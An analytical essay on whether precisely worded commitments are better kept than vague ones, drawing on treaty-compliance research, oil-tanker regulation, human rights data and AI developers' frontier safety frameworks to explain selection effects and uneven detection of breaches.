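# Whether Precisely Worded Commitments Are Better Kept Than Vague Ones

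## Precise wording, vague wording and what it means to keep a commitment

A commitment is a promise by a state, a company or a person to act in a certain way. Governments make commitments in treaties. Companies make them in public pledges, in codes of conduct for their suppliers and, since 2023, in documents about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The wording ranges from vague to precise. An AI developer could promise to test its most powerful models for serious dangers and to act responsibly on the results. Or it could promise that by 1 March 2027 its head of safety will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and will publish the results within thirty days.

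Whether the developer is likelier to keep the first promise or the second depends on what counts as keeping a promise, and on which feature of the wording is supposed to make the difference. The second seems likelier to be kept, because the head of safety knows what to do and by when, and anyone can check in April whether the results came out. But it is also much easier to break. Publishing on the thirty-first day would breach it, whereas almost any developer that tests anything at all could claim to have kept the first.

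### Precision, obligation and delegation

Precision is how exactly a text specifies who must do what, when and under what conditions. Obligation is how strongly the text binds its author. The two promises above differ in precision but hardly in obligation, since the developer commits itself outright in both. If the second promise said that the head of safety "aims to" run the tests, the obligation would be weaker, but the date, the threshold and the responsible officer would be just as exact.

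This separation comes from research on treaties. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) describe how law-like an international arrangement is along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have given a third party, such as a court, the authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

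The treaties on the ozone layer show that precision can change while legal obligation stays the same. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was legally binding, but most of its substantive commitments were general exhortations. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise, elaborate rules that were equally binding, but still gave third parties little authority over them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on European security, is moderately precise, although its parties made clear that it was not legally binding. Obligation also varies by degree. Abbott and colleagues identify intermediate forms between an unconditional duty and an express denial of any duty, including escape clauses, duties that depend on national circumstances, and promises merely to "endeavor" to do something.

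The effect of imprecise wording depends partly on whether the parties delegate its interpretation to someone else. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community were mostly quite imprecise, but European courts and regulators interpreted them for decades and produced a detailed body of law. Where no such authority exists, the parties bound by a loose rule usually interpret it themselves. This is true of most corporate pledges, so a company that has promised to "act responsibly" normally also judges whether it did.

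None of the three dimensions covers whether anyone obeys the rule. Abbott and colleagues left obedience out on purpose, because including it in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether more law-like rules produce more obedience.

### Vague terms and general terms

"Vague" and "general" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. A rule is general if it applies to a broad range of situations, which is how Mahoney and Sanchirico use the word in *General and Specific Legal Rules*.

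The standard example is a rule that prohibits vehicles in a public park. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced it in 1958, and Schauer (2008) traces the argument that followed in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful ones. An ordinary car falls in the core, while bicycles and roller skates fall in the penumbra, where the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule applies.

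It is hard to decide whether a ban on vehicles covers bicycles because the boundaries of "vehicle" are unclear, not because the term is broad. A ban on every object heavier than fifty kilograms would cover far more and leave almost no doubtful cases. Even a rule as narrow as a ban on heavily laden horse-drawn carriages would leave many, because someone has to decide what "heavily" means. Advice to make a commitment "more specific" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean narrowing the commitment or making it more precise. A developer that replaces "dangerous capabilities" with "the ability to design nerve agents" has narrowed its promise and may have made it a little more precise, but it no longer promises anything about cyberattacks. A promise can also be imprecise because it omits a detail. "We will test every model" has few borderline cases, but it doesn't specify when the testing will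 happen.

Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in the same year, doubted that even the core was secure. Suppose a working military truck is to be mounted on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could say whether the rule covered it without knowing the rule's purpose. Even a reader who only partly agrees with Fuller can accept that precise wording can settle what the letter of a promise covers and still leave a gap between the letter and the purpose.

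### Compliance, effect and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what the text requires, whatever the reason. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, adopts a similar definition from the political scientist Oran Young and warns that an agreement can achieve high compliance with little impact on the problem it addresses. The effect of a commitment, by contrast, is the difference between what the party did and what it would have done without the commitment.

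Complying with a promise is different from changing behaviour because of it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that every factory in a district promises to emit no more than 100 tonnes of soot a year. One factory has emitted 80 tonnes a year for a decade and does so again. It complies, but the promise has changed nothing. Another factory emitted 300 tonnes last year. It had already decided to close an old furnace, which would have cut its emissions to 150 tonnes. Because of the promise, it also fits filters and emits 110 tonnes. This factory is in breach, even though the promise reduced its emissions by 40 tonnes, from 150 to 110.

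Counting kept promises would rank these two factories in the wrong order. Comparing emissions before and after would also mislead, since the second factory's emissions fell by 190 tonnes and the promise accounts for only 40 of them. The other 150 tonnes is an estimate of how much emissions would have fallen without the promise. Every claim about a promise's effect depends on such an estimate, because nobody ever observes what a party would have done without its promise.

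Depth is how far a commitment requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway. The promise has no depth for the factory that was going to emit 80 tonnes, but it has a depth of 50 tonnes for the one that was going to emit 150, which made 40 tonnes of that cut. The same promise can be deep for one signatory and shallow for another. Depth is also relevant to enforcement. Simmons reports an argument by Downs and colleagues that states will comply with agreements that are a real burden to them only if there is some enforcement, whereas persuasion and negotiation may be enough for easier ones.

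Precision is easy to confuse with depth because an exact number looks demanding. Abbott and colleagues give a counterexample, which they credit to Schauer, in which drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour face a limit of 55. The rule is precise but doesn't require them to slow down. If the same drivers are told to "drive slowly" and take that to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, they slow to 40, so the vaguer instruction has the larger effect. Abbott and colleagues do not think this is the usual case, though. For most rules without a third party to interpret them, they expect loose wording to weaken the rule's impact by inviting self-interested readings.

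### Frontier safety frameworks and bindingness scores

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and how it will respond to those risks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation that first proposed the idea. Many of the promises in these frameworks are conditional commitments, in which the developer promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of capability.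 A bindingness score is an outside reader's numerical rating of how firmly and exactly the text of such a commitment binds the developer.

Published assessments combine how binding commitments are with other qualities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These scores depend partly on wording, since "we may consider" earns less than "we will", but also on coverage, since a framework gets no credit for a practice it omits, however firm its other commitments are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades safety frameworks as one of several domains, with grades from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. *Silent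 Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to coding bindingness alone. It places each commitment on a scale of obligation from "must" to "may" and counts changes of threshold, responsible actor and consequence separately.

That separation is useful because real frameworks combine firm verbs with vague content, and vice versa. In the versions that METR quotes, Amazon "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, which commits it to act but lets it decide what is appropriate. xAI gave quantitative thresholds but said only that it "may utilize" them, so it did not commit to using them. On a single scale, the two passages could get the same score despite this difference.

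The law can also create an obligation where the company's own wording does not. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a developer commits only to "appropriate" safeguards, it is hard to see what a regulator could cite as one.

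### How wording and conduct could be linked

Even if the parties to a large set of promises kept the precise ones more often, the wording may not have changed their conduct. That finding could arise in two other ways.

Precise promises can show high compliance because of selection: parties choose which promises to make. A developer that already tests every model before release loses little by promising to do so by a fixed date, while one with no such plans has good reason to prefer vague wording or to sign nothing.

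The other is that outsiders notice some breaches and miss others. Suppose parties break 30 of every 100 promises, whether precise or vague, and outsiders detect 27 of the breaches among the precise promises and 3 among the vague. Parties would then appear to have kept 73% of precise promises and 97% of vague ones. An assessor who counts a promise as kept only on positive proof could easily reach the opposite ranking from the same conduct, because it is hard to prove that anyone kept a vague promise. Selection and uneven detection can each produce a correlation between wording and recorded compliance even when wording has no effect on compliance. They can also bias the results in opposite directions, and so hide a real effect.

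Precise wording could also itself make parties more likely to keep a commitment, most simply by helping them understand it. Simmons notes that an agreement's text often permits a range of interpretations, and that parties sometimes try in good faith to comply and still fall short. Exact wording would help a willing party that might otherwise misread its duty, but not one that lacked the money or skill to carry it out. A precise promise might also prompt action the way a plan does, because the person responsible already knows what to do when the named situation arrives, without having to decide again.

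On one account that Simmons reviews, states expect breaking an agreement to damage their reputation, and an agreement increases that damage by making their conduct easier to see. A critic who can name the missed date has a stronger case than one who complains that a company was not responsible enough. The clarity that puts more breaches on record may therefore also deter some of them.

Precise wording can make a commitment easier to evade. A party that knows exactly what a rule forbids can stop just short of it, or follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, which is known as creative compliance. Feldman and Smith (2013), in *Behavioral Equity*, discuss how parties exploit gaps in specific rules. They also set out the economic argument that risk-averse people comply more when a standard is ambiguous. This argument presumably requires someone with the power to penalise those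 who guess wrong. Otherwise, an ambiguous standard is just as likely to encourage violations as to deter them.

Finally, a party that wrote its own promise can often rewrite it. An exact threshold gives a developer a reason to edit the document before a model crosses it, after which the developer complies fully with the current text. The developer has less need to edit a vague promise, because it can usually interpret the wording to fit whatever it has decided to do. Of the changes that Zhu traced between successive versions of frontier safety frameworks, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. However, language models did most of that coding, and no second human coder checked it. The 75% figure also combines commitments of every strength, so it doesn't show whether developers rewrite exact promises more often than vague ones.

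## Whether parties only sign precise promises they already meant to keep

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. By the early 1990s a group of political scientists and international lawyers had documented this in many areas of regulation. They concluded that punishment must matter little, since states complied well even though almost nobody punished violations. They blamed breaches on ambiguous texts, weak administrations and events outside a government's control.

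In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply with treaties, but argued that this is often because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The same objection applies to any attempt to judge promises by how often parties keep them, including a comparison of precise promises with vague ones.

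### The school orchestras

They illustrate the objection with an invented story. A school board member doubts that cutting music funding does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. The players make about the same small number of mistakes in both, and she concludes that rehearsals do not improve orchestras. But orchestras want to avoid embarrassment, so those in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't tell from the number of mistakes what effect the cuts had.

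The argument about treaties works the same way. Of the many treaties governments could sign, some would be much harder to keep than others, and governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect the parties to break all the time. The treaties that exist therefore tend to be the ones governments find easy to keep. Compliance with them would be high whether governments keep whatever they sign or mostly sign what they would have done anyway.

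So a compliance rate alone cannot show whether a treaty changed anyone's conduct. Downs and colleagues also concede that finding a flaw in the other side's statistics does not prove that enforcement matters. They make that case separately, with a model of punishments for breaking tariff agreements. To apply the orchestra argument to real treaties, they needed some evidence of the treaties' depth.

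Much of the cooperation that Downs and colleagues found was shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, let the number of missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40%. Both agreements set exact numbers but required little. The Montreal Protocol is a bigger problem for the case for precise treaties, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. Downs and colleagues cite an analysis by Murdoch and Sandler, which concluded that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make.

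Some treaties fit this pattern less well. The START agreement cut nuclear warheads by 40% and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of the Soviet Union, which soon ceased to exist. That is a fair point, but it means their verdict on each treaty depends on the baseline they choose, and they call their own measure of depth crude.

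### How sincere firms can make precise wording look effective

The orchestra argument is about how much a promise demands. Applying it to wording requires also assuming that parties who will keep their promises anyway are more willing to word them precisely. For example, a developer that already tests its models loses little by promising to do so by a specific date.

An invented example shows how large the resulting illusion could be. Suppose 1,000 firms each make one promise. Of the 600 sincere firms, 70% use precise wording and 90% keep their promise. Of the other 400, 20% use precise wording and 30% keep their promise. Within each group, precise and vague promises are kept at the same rate.

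| | Precise promises | Of which kept | Vague promises | Of which kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 sincere firms | 420 | 378 | 180 | 162 |
| 400 other firms | 80 | 24 | 320 | 96 |
| All firms | 500 | 402 (80%) | 500 | 258 (52%) |

Firms keep 80% of the precise promises and 52% of the vague ones, although the wording doesn't affect any firm's behavior. The whole gap arises because sincere firms wrote most of the precise promises.

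Precise wording may well have some effect in practice. If it made every firm 5 percentage points more likely to keep its promise, the gap in this example would be 34 points instead of 29. But someone who saw only the totals could not tell that 5 of those points came from the wording and 29 from differences between the firms.

### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Three papers tried to separate these explanations for one clause of one treaty. Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires a government to keep its current account free from restriction, which means making foreign currency available when payments for imports or interest on foreign loans come due. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting this obligation, but once it accepts, it cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. Every country that accepts takes on the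 same text, so the dispute is about the effect of signing rather than of precise wording, but the problem of selection is the same.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that signing does change what governments do. The IMF rarely punishes violations, so the penalty she had in mind was damage to a government's reputation with traders and investors. In her view, a clear written standard makes reversing course more damaging to that reputation, because everyone expects the same conduct and the IMF's board can interpret the rule authoritatively. Regular consultations with IMF staff add to the damage by making policy visible.

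Simmons used yearly records for up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). The 50-point gap reflects both the effect of signing and every other difference between the two groups. Simmons adjusted for differences she could measure, such as economic growth, the volatility of trade prices and the use of IMF loans. She estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

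Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to examine what countries did before they signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before signature. With the measured factors held equal, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. This may be because the IMF first urged members to remove their restrictions, and usually urged them to sign only after they had done so. On this reading, countries signed because they had already liberalised.

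Von Stein thought it unlikely that governments had liberalised to build a good reputation before signing. If they had, the treaty would deserve some of the credit. But countries were more likely to have restrictions in later years than in the year they signed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect a reputation. Future signatories had also restricted payments less often than countries that never signed, even decades before signing.

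To isolate the effect of signing, von Stein built a selection model with three equations. One predicts whether a country signs, another whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and the third whether a non-signatory does. Each equation includes a term for unmeasured influences, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. For signatories, the estimated correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and those on restrictions was −0.53, so the influences that led countries to sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. An ordinary regression wrongly includes this tendency in the treaty's estimated effect. In von Stein's model, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points for countries in their first year without restrictions, and by almost nothing after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the ordinary regression's estimate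 to selection, depending on the year.

Selection can also make precise wording look less effective than it is. Von Stein gives the example of a drug that sick people choose to take and healthy people refuse. Someone who simply compared the two groups might conclude that a good drug was useless. Similarly, if regulators demanded precise promises mainly from firms with bad records, those promises could be broken more often than vague ones even if precise wording helped.

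Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the journal. They agreed that governments usually sign only if they expect to comply, but argued that signing can still restrain a sincere government if a later crisis makes it want to bring restrictions back. They also argued that if governments liberalised before signing in order to sign, the treaty's effect was larger than Simmons had first estimated.

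Simmons and Hopkins also found a serious statistical fault in the selection model. One of its variables equalled one only in the years after a country had signed, so it identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. They then reran the model on the assumption that there was no hidden selection. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect of signing was 16.4 points under that assumption and 12.9 points when the model allowed for hidden selection. Hidden selection therefore explained less than 4 points of the fall from 27. Most of the rest came from other modelling choices, above all how to represent the time since a country's last restriction. The comparison damages von Stein's interpretation, although it relies on a model whose estimates Simmons and Hopkins had just told readers to reject.

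They made their own estimate by matching each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They divided the records into six-year periods and found 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year, with 1,634 candidates for comparison. Each pair had to have the same average record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. The method also balanced the two groups on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. They matched 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. They estimated that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature and by 24.2 points in the year after. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from −0.7 to 35.6 points for the year of signature and from 3.9 to 43.1 for the year after.

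Matching can only balance what researchers have measured, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Suppose two governments have identical records so far, but only one has decided to open its economy next year. If that government then signs and liberalises, matching will attribute the change to the treaty, even though it might have happened anyway. This is especially a concern in the year of signature, because the IMF generally did not let a country sign while it still had restrictions. The matched countries also differ from signatories as a whole. In one of the matched samples, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signing, so the estimates mostly describe countries that had not liberalised well in advance.

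The papers do not establish how much of the early liberalisation happened because governments wanted to sign. All of these estimates are probably too low if much of it did, but they may be too high if governments liberalised for other reasons and then found signing easy. The fall from 70% to 31% is consistent with either explanation. Both sides accept that simply comparing signatories with non-signatories is misleading, and none of their estimates is close to the raw gap of 50 points.

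### Whether the text affects who signs

The wording of Article VIII is the same for every country, so selection there differs from selection in the invented example, where the wording influences who signs.

Research on human rights treaties provides some evidence of this. Mulesky and Sandholtz (2019), in *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter?*, coded every provision of ten global treaties for the strength and precision of its obligations. In a later version, *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter for Ratification?*, Mulesky, Sandholtz and Zvobgo (2024) found that states were less likely to ratify treaties with more demanding obligations. They reason that each such obligation gives someone another ground for challenging the government. But the research counts both strong and precise wording as signs of a demanding obligation, so the finding does not show that precision alone deters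 states. Fewer ratifications also raise the compliance rate only if the states that stay away are the ones that would have complied least.

Kassab and Zaki's *Agree to Disagree?* (2020) supplies this link with a model of environmental agreements. In the model, countries differ in institutional capacity, roughly the strength of their political and administrative systems, and each country knows its own capacity better than the others do. Negotiators bargain over how precise the agreement should be. A vaguer text lets a country stray further from the common policy before it is in breach. The model predicts that high-capacity countries are more likely to ratify precise agreements and to comply with them, so part of a precise agreement's good record could be due to which countries joined it.

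This model does not require any party to be insincere. A government may fully intend to cut its emissions but avoid an exact deadline because it doubts that its ministries can meet one. Outsiders would be wrong to take its vague wording as a sign of bad faith, though they should still expect a worse result.

Kassab and Zaki tested their predictions on five agreements between 1980 and 2018 and found that vagueness made countries less likely to ratify. This seems to contradict the human rights research, where demanding texts kept states away, but the two measures are quite different. Agreements score higher on the environmental index for exact targets, but also for monitoring, sanctions and incentives for developing countries, and incentives could attract members however exact the targets were. With only five agreements, it is also hard to separate the effect of precision from that of everything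 else that distinguishes, say, the Paris Agreement from the Montreal Protocol. The evidence that wording affects who signs is reasonably good, but it does not establish whether precision alone makes countries more or less likely to sign, or by how much.

### What each method can remove

The invented firms are useful for comparing the methods because wording has no effect on them, so a good method should find none.

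Matching removes differences that researchers can observe. Suppose they can't observe sincerity but can see which firms employ a compliance officer, and that 80% of sincere firms and 20% of the others do. The gap between how often precise and vague promises are kept then shrinks from 29 points to 16 among firms with an officer, but only to 27 among firms without one. Matching on this characteristic removes some of the spurious gap, but the researchers couldn't tell how much remained.

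Comparing a party's record before and after it changes its wording removes the influence of whatever stays constant about that party. A firm that kept 90% of its promises when they were vague and keeps 90% now that they are precise shows no improvement, so its high rate isn't mistaken for an effect of precision. If researchers also subtract the change over the same years among firms that kept their old wording, they remove trends that affect all firms. The method fails when the firm itself changes around the time it changes its wording. For example, a new chief executive might clean up the factories and also publish exact targets. Von Stein suggests something similar happens with Article VIII: a country's leaders convert to the IMF's economic views, remove restrictions and sign about four years later.

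An instrument is something that pushes parties towards one kind of wording and has no other influence on their conduct. Suppose a trade association picks half of the firms at random and sends them a template with blanks for dates and amounts. More of those firms will write precise promises. Researchers then compare all the firms that received the template with all those that did not, whatever each firm went on to write. In the example, both groups would keep 66% of their promises, correctly showing no effect. If the template had raised the share of precise promises from 50% to 70% and the share of kept promises by 2 points, the implied effect of precise wording would be 10 points for the firms that the template persuaded. An instrument can remove selection effects even when nobody has measured their causes, but good instruments are hard to find. Simmons and Hopkins complained that von Stein's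 model used several variables to predict signing without any argument that they affected restrictions only through signing.

Selection models are also meant to remove unmeasured differences, but they depend on an assumption about how those differences are distributed. Von Stein's model assumes that the unmeasured influences on signing and on restrictions jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Without a convincing instrument, the correction may rest entirely on that assumption, which nobody can check directly.

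Specialists remain cautious about all of these methods. *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (Lupu 2013) describes significant limitations in earlier approaches and proposes a spatial model of treaty commitment instead. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the field, judges the available methods "highly imperfect".

### Why a screen still helps to predict conduct

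Someone who only wants to predict what a party will do needs these corrections much less. Of the invented firms, 60% are sincere, but the share is 84% among those that wrote precise promises and 36% among those that wrote vague ones. A customer who knows nothing else about two firms should expect the one with the precise promise to keep it about 80% of the time and the one with the vague promise to keep it about 52% of the time. The wording helps the customer predict this because sincere firms are more likely to write precise promises.

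The same customer would gain nothing by persuading an insincere firm to add dates and amounts to its promise, because the firm would still keep 30% of its promises. Precise wording would also become a weaker sign of sincerity, since insincere firms would have written a larger share of the precise promises. The same could happen if outsiders began to reward precise text.

According to Simmons's review, the burdens a government must take on before it can join a treaty screen out those that don't mean to comply, while the consequences it would face for a violation can constrain it later. She adds that models of screening predict compliance but don't explain it, because they don't account for why some governments were committed to begin with.

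Von Stein thought that Article VIII signatories kept payments open mainly because the effort required to qualify screened out governments that did not intend to. A signature was therefore good evidence of the intentions investors cared about, but only those of the government in office at the time. She found that the commitment did little to constrain a country if the conditions that had led it to sign later changed. An investor with a ten-year loan to that country would therefore need to know whether the treaty also constrains governments, because screening gives no protection if a new government with different views takes office in the third year.

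## Why breaches of vague commitments go unrecorded

Researchers who solved the problem of selection would still need to know which promises the parties had broken. They seldom observe breaches directly, so they rely on inspections, court cases, news stories and the parties' own reports. A breach can be missed at several stages before it reaches any of these sources.

A breach appears in a dataset only if an outsider can see what the party did, the text of the promise makes that conduct a breach, and someone records it where a researcher will find it. If any of these conditions fails, the dataset contains no breach, and the party will often appear to have complied.

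The main problem with vague wording is that it makes it hard to decide whether an action was a breach, even when the facts are public. Suppose a former employee reveals that an AI developer released a model after two days of safety testing. If the developer had promised thirty days, it clearly broke its promise. If it had promised "adequate" testing, it can argue that two days were adequate for this model, and a careful researcher may have no good reason to record a breach.

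Real cases are often harder to judge, because the conduct can be as unclear as the text. Simmons notes that governments often act in deliberately ambiguous ways or stall, under conditions that make their conduct hard to verify. A government that promised to end a practice "as soon as possible" and is still setting up committees three years later may be breaking its word, or it may just be slow.

Even a visible, clear-cut breach may never be entered in a dataset. International rules set exact limits on the oil that tankers may discharge at sea. But in October 1995 the British government told Parliament that its Coastguard Agency did not record illegal discharges by type of vessel (Hansard, 1995). The agency did have details of 53 significant incidents between 1990 and 1994 in which its pollution unit had been directly involved. Tankers were involved in 37 of them, mostly because of collisions,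 groundings and breakdowns, and one case had led to a successful prosecution. Nobody could work out from these figures how often tankers obeyed the limits. A party that keeps its own record, such as a company with an emissions target, can also leave a missed target out of its next report.

### How the scoring rule can decide the ranking

Researchers have to decide what to do with promises for which they have no evidence either way. They might presume that a party kept its promise unless they find a breach. In that case:

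recorded compliance = 1 − (breach rate × detection rate)

The breach rate is the share of promises that the parties broke, and the detection rate is the share of those breaches that appear in the dataset. The formula assumes that nobody records a kept promise as broken.

Suppose parties keep 70% of their precise promises and 50% of their vague ones, and that the dataset captures 90% of the breaches of precise promises but only 20% of the breaches of vague ones. Recorded compliance is then 1 − (0.3 × 0.9), or 73%, for the precise promises and 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 90%, for the vague ones. The vague promises appear to be better kept, even though the parties broke them more often.

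Much smaller differences in detection would also reverse the order. The parties in this example break vague promises 1.67 times as often as precise ones, so vague promises look better kept if breaches of precise promises are more than 1.67 times as likely to be detected. If researchers detect 90% of the breaches of precise promises, they need to detect more than 54% of the breaches of vague ones to get the order right.

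A stricter researcher might count a promise as kept only if there is public proof. Recorded compliance is then the share of promises that the parties kept, multiplied by the share of kept promises with proof. If parties keep 70% of precise promises and 50% of vague ones, and proof exists for 90% of the kept precise promises and 20% of the kept vague ones, recorded compliance is 63% for precise promises and 10% for vague ones. The order is correct, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 53. Precise promises would also appear better kept if the true rates were 50% for precise promises and 70% for vague ones, because recorded compliance would be 45% and 14%.

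| Out of 100 promises | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with public proof | 63 | 10 |
| Kept, without proof | 7 | 40 |
| Broken, but undetected | 3 | 40 |
| Broken and detected | 27 | 10 |
| Counted as kept if researchers presume compliance | 73 | 90 |
| Counted as kept if researchers demand proof | 63 | 10 |

The two scoring rules differ only in how they treat promises with no evidence either way, which make up 10 of the precise promises and 80 of the vague ones. Without any presumption about those promises, the keeping rate could be anywhere from 63% to 73% for precise promises and from 10% to 90% for vague ones. Any ranking of the two therefore depends on how the researcher scores a lack of evidence. For instance, a study that scores AI companies on their White House commitments by what they have publicly disclosed is likely to give lower scores to secretive companies as well as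 to those that broke their commitments.

Dropping the unresolved cases gives the right compliance rates only if kept and broken promises are equally likely to leave evidence. They are in this example, so the calculation would correctly give 70% for precise promises (63 out of 90) and 50% for vague ones (10 out of 20). If just 5% of the breaches of vague promises left evidence, the same calculation would put compliance with them at 80%.

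The true rate of 50% is a simplification because it assumes that someone who knew all the facts could say which vague promises the parties had kept. In a borderline case, such as a developer that promised "adequate" testing and tested for two days, even the developer's own files might not settle whether it kept the promise.

### Oil tankers and rules that inspectors can check

The assumption in the invented example, that breaches of precise promises are easier to detect, doesn't always hold. Research on oil tankers shows that an exact rule can still be very hard to police.

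After delivering their cargo, tankers used to wash out some of their tanks with sea water, fill others with ballast water and discharge the oily mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left in the tanks at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker's voyage. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way. Crude oil floats a long way, so people on a beach could see it without knowing which ship it came from.

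The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, limits these discharges in three ways:

- Within 50 miles of a coast and in specially protected areas, tankers may discharge only "clean ballast", which leaves no visible trace of oil on the water.
- Elsewhere, they may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile.
- On any one ballast voyage, they may discharge no more than 1/15,000 of their cargo capacity. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, this is less than 7 tons.

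MARPOL also requires tankers to carry certain equipment. Segregated ballast tanks keep ballast water out of the cargo tanks, and crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of sea water. Large tankers built before 1980 must have one or the other. Those built between 1980 and 1982 must have segregated tanks, and newer ones must have both. According to the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003), the requirements start at 20,000 tonnes deadweight (the weight a ship can carry).

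Both sets of rules are exact, but the equipment is much easier to check than the discharges. Inspectors can look for the equipment in any port or while the ship is under construction, and port authorities can detain a ship that lacks it. To catch illegal discharges, governments had to rely on air and naval patrols, or on inspectors in oil-exporting countries who noticed that a tanker had arrived with suspiciously clean tanks.

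Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences in membership can't explain the result. In a book on the subject, Mitchell calls the discharge limits a failed strategy and the equipment standards a successful one.

Cost doesn't explain the difference either. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful procedures under the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies supported the limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rule. The savings may have failed to secure compliance partly because independent tanker owners had to do the work of conserving the oil, much of which belonged to the cargo owners.

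Presuming that tankers obeyed the limits unless they were caught could not have produced this result either, because it would have overstated compliance with the limits and so understated the gap that Mitchell found. A researcher who demanded proof of compliance could have overstated the gap.

Since both rules were exact, precision can't account for the difference in compliance. Another of Mitchell's papers, *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), supports this. The early rules on oil pollution owed most to British leadership. The United States later led the creation of a much stronger system, which Mitchell describes as having "no more specific rules" than its predecessor.

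Visibility may not explain the whole difference. A captain can break a discharge limit on every voyage, but an owner usually decides whether to fit segregated tanks just once, when ordering the ship. Mitchell (1994) argues in another article that the successful rules worked largely by preventing violations. The equipment rule therefore left fewer opportunities for cheating than the discharge limits did, as well as making cheating easier for inspectors to detect.

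The case also doesn't show that precision is useless, because neither rule was vague. If MARPOL had required only "suitable equipment", inspectors could still have seen what each tanker carried, but they couldn't have said which tankers were in breach. Exact wording helps inspectors classify conduct as a breach, but they can detect the conduct only if it leaves a trace that someone can check. An exact number may even make breaches harder to detect, because an oily sheen, which is enough to breach the clean-ballast rule, is presumably easier to spot from an aircraft than the difference between 50 and 70 litres per mile.

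AI developers' promises also vary in how easily the public can check them. Anyone can see whether a developer has met an exact deadline for publishing test results. A promise to give outside experts 200 hours with a model before its release is just as exact, but the public has to rely on the developer's account unless the experts are free to discuss their access.

### Human rights records under closer scrutiny

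Parties may behave better when they know that others can see what they do, which can make the records even more misleading. Suppose a new inspection system raises the detection rate from 20% to 90%, and parties respond by breaking 30% of their promises instead of 50%. Recorded breaches would rise from 10% to 27% of promises, so inspection would appear to have worsened compliance when it had improved it.

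Something similar may have happened in human rights research. Researchers produce the most widely used measures of political repression by scoring each country from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. On these scales, average respect for human rights barely changed over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments' conduct did improve, but that monitors' standards rose as they looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse.

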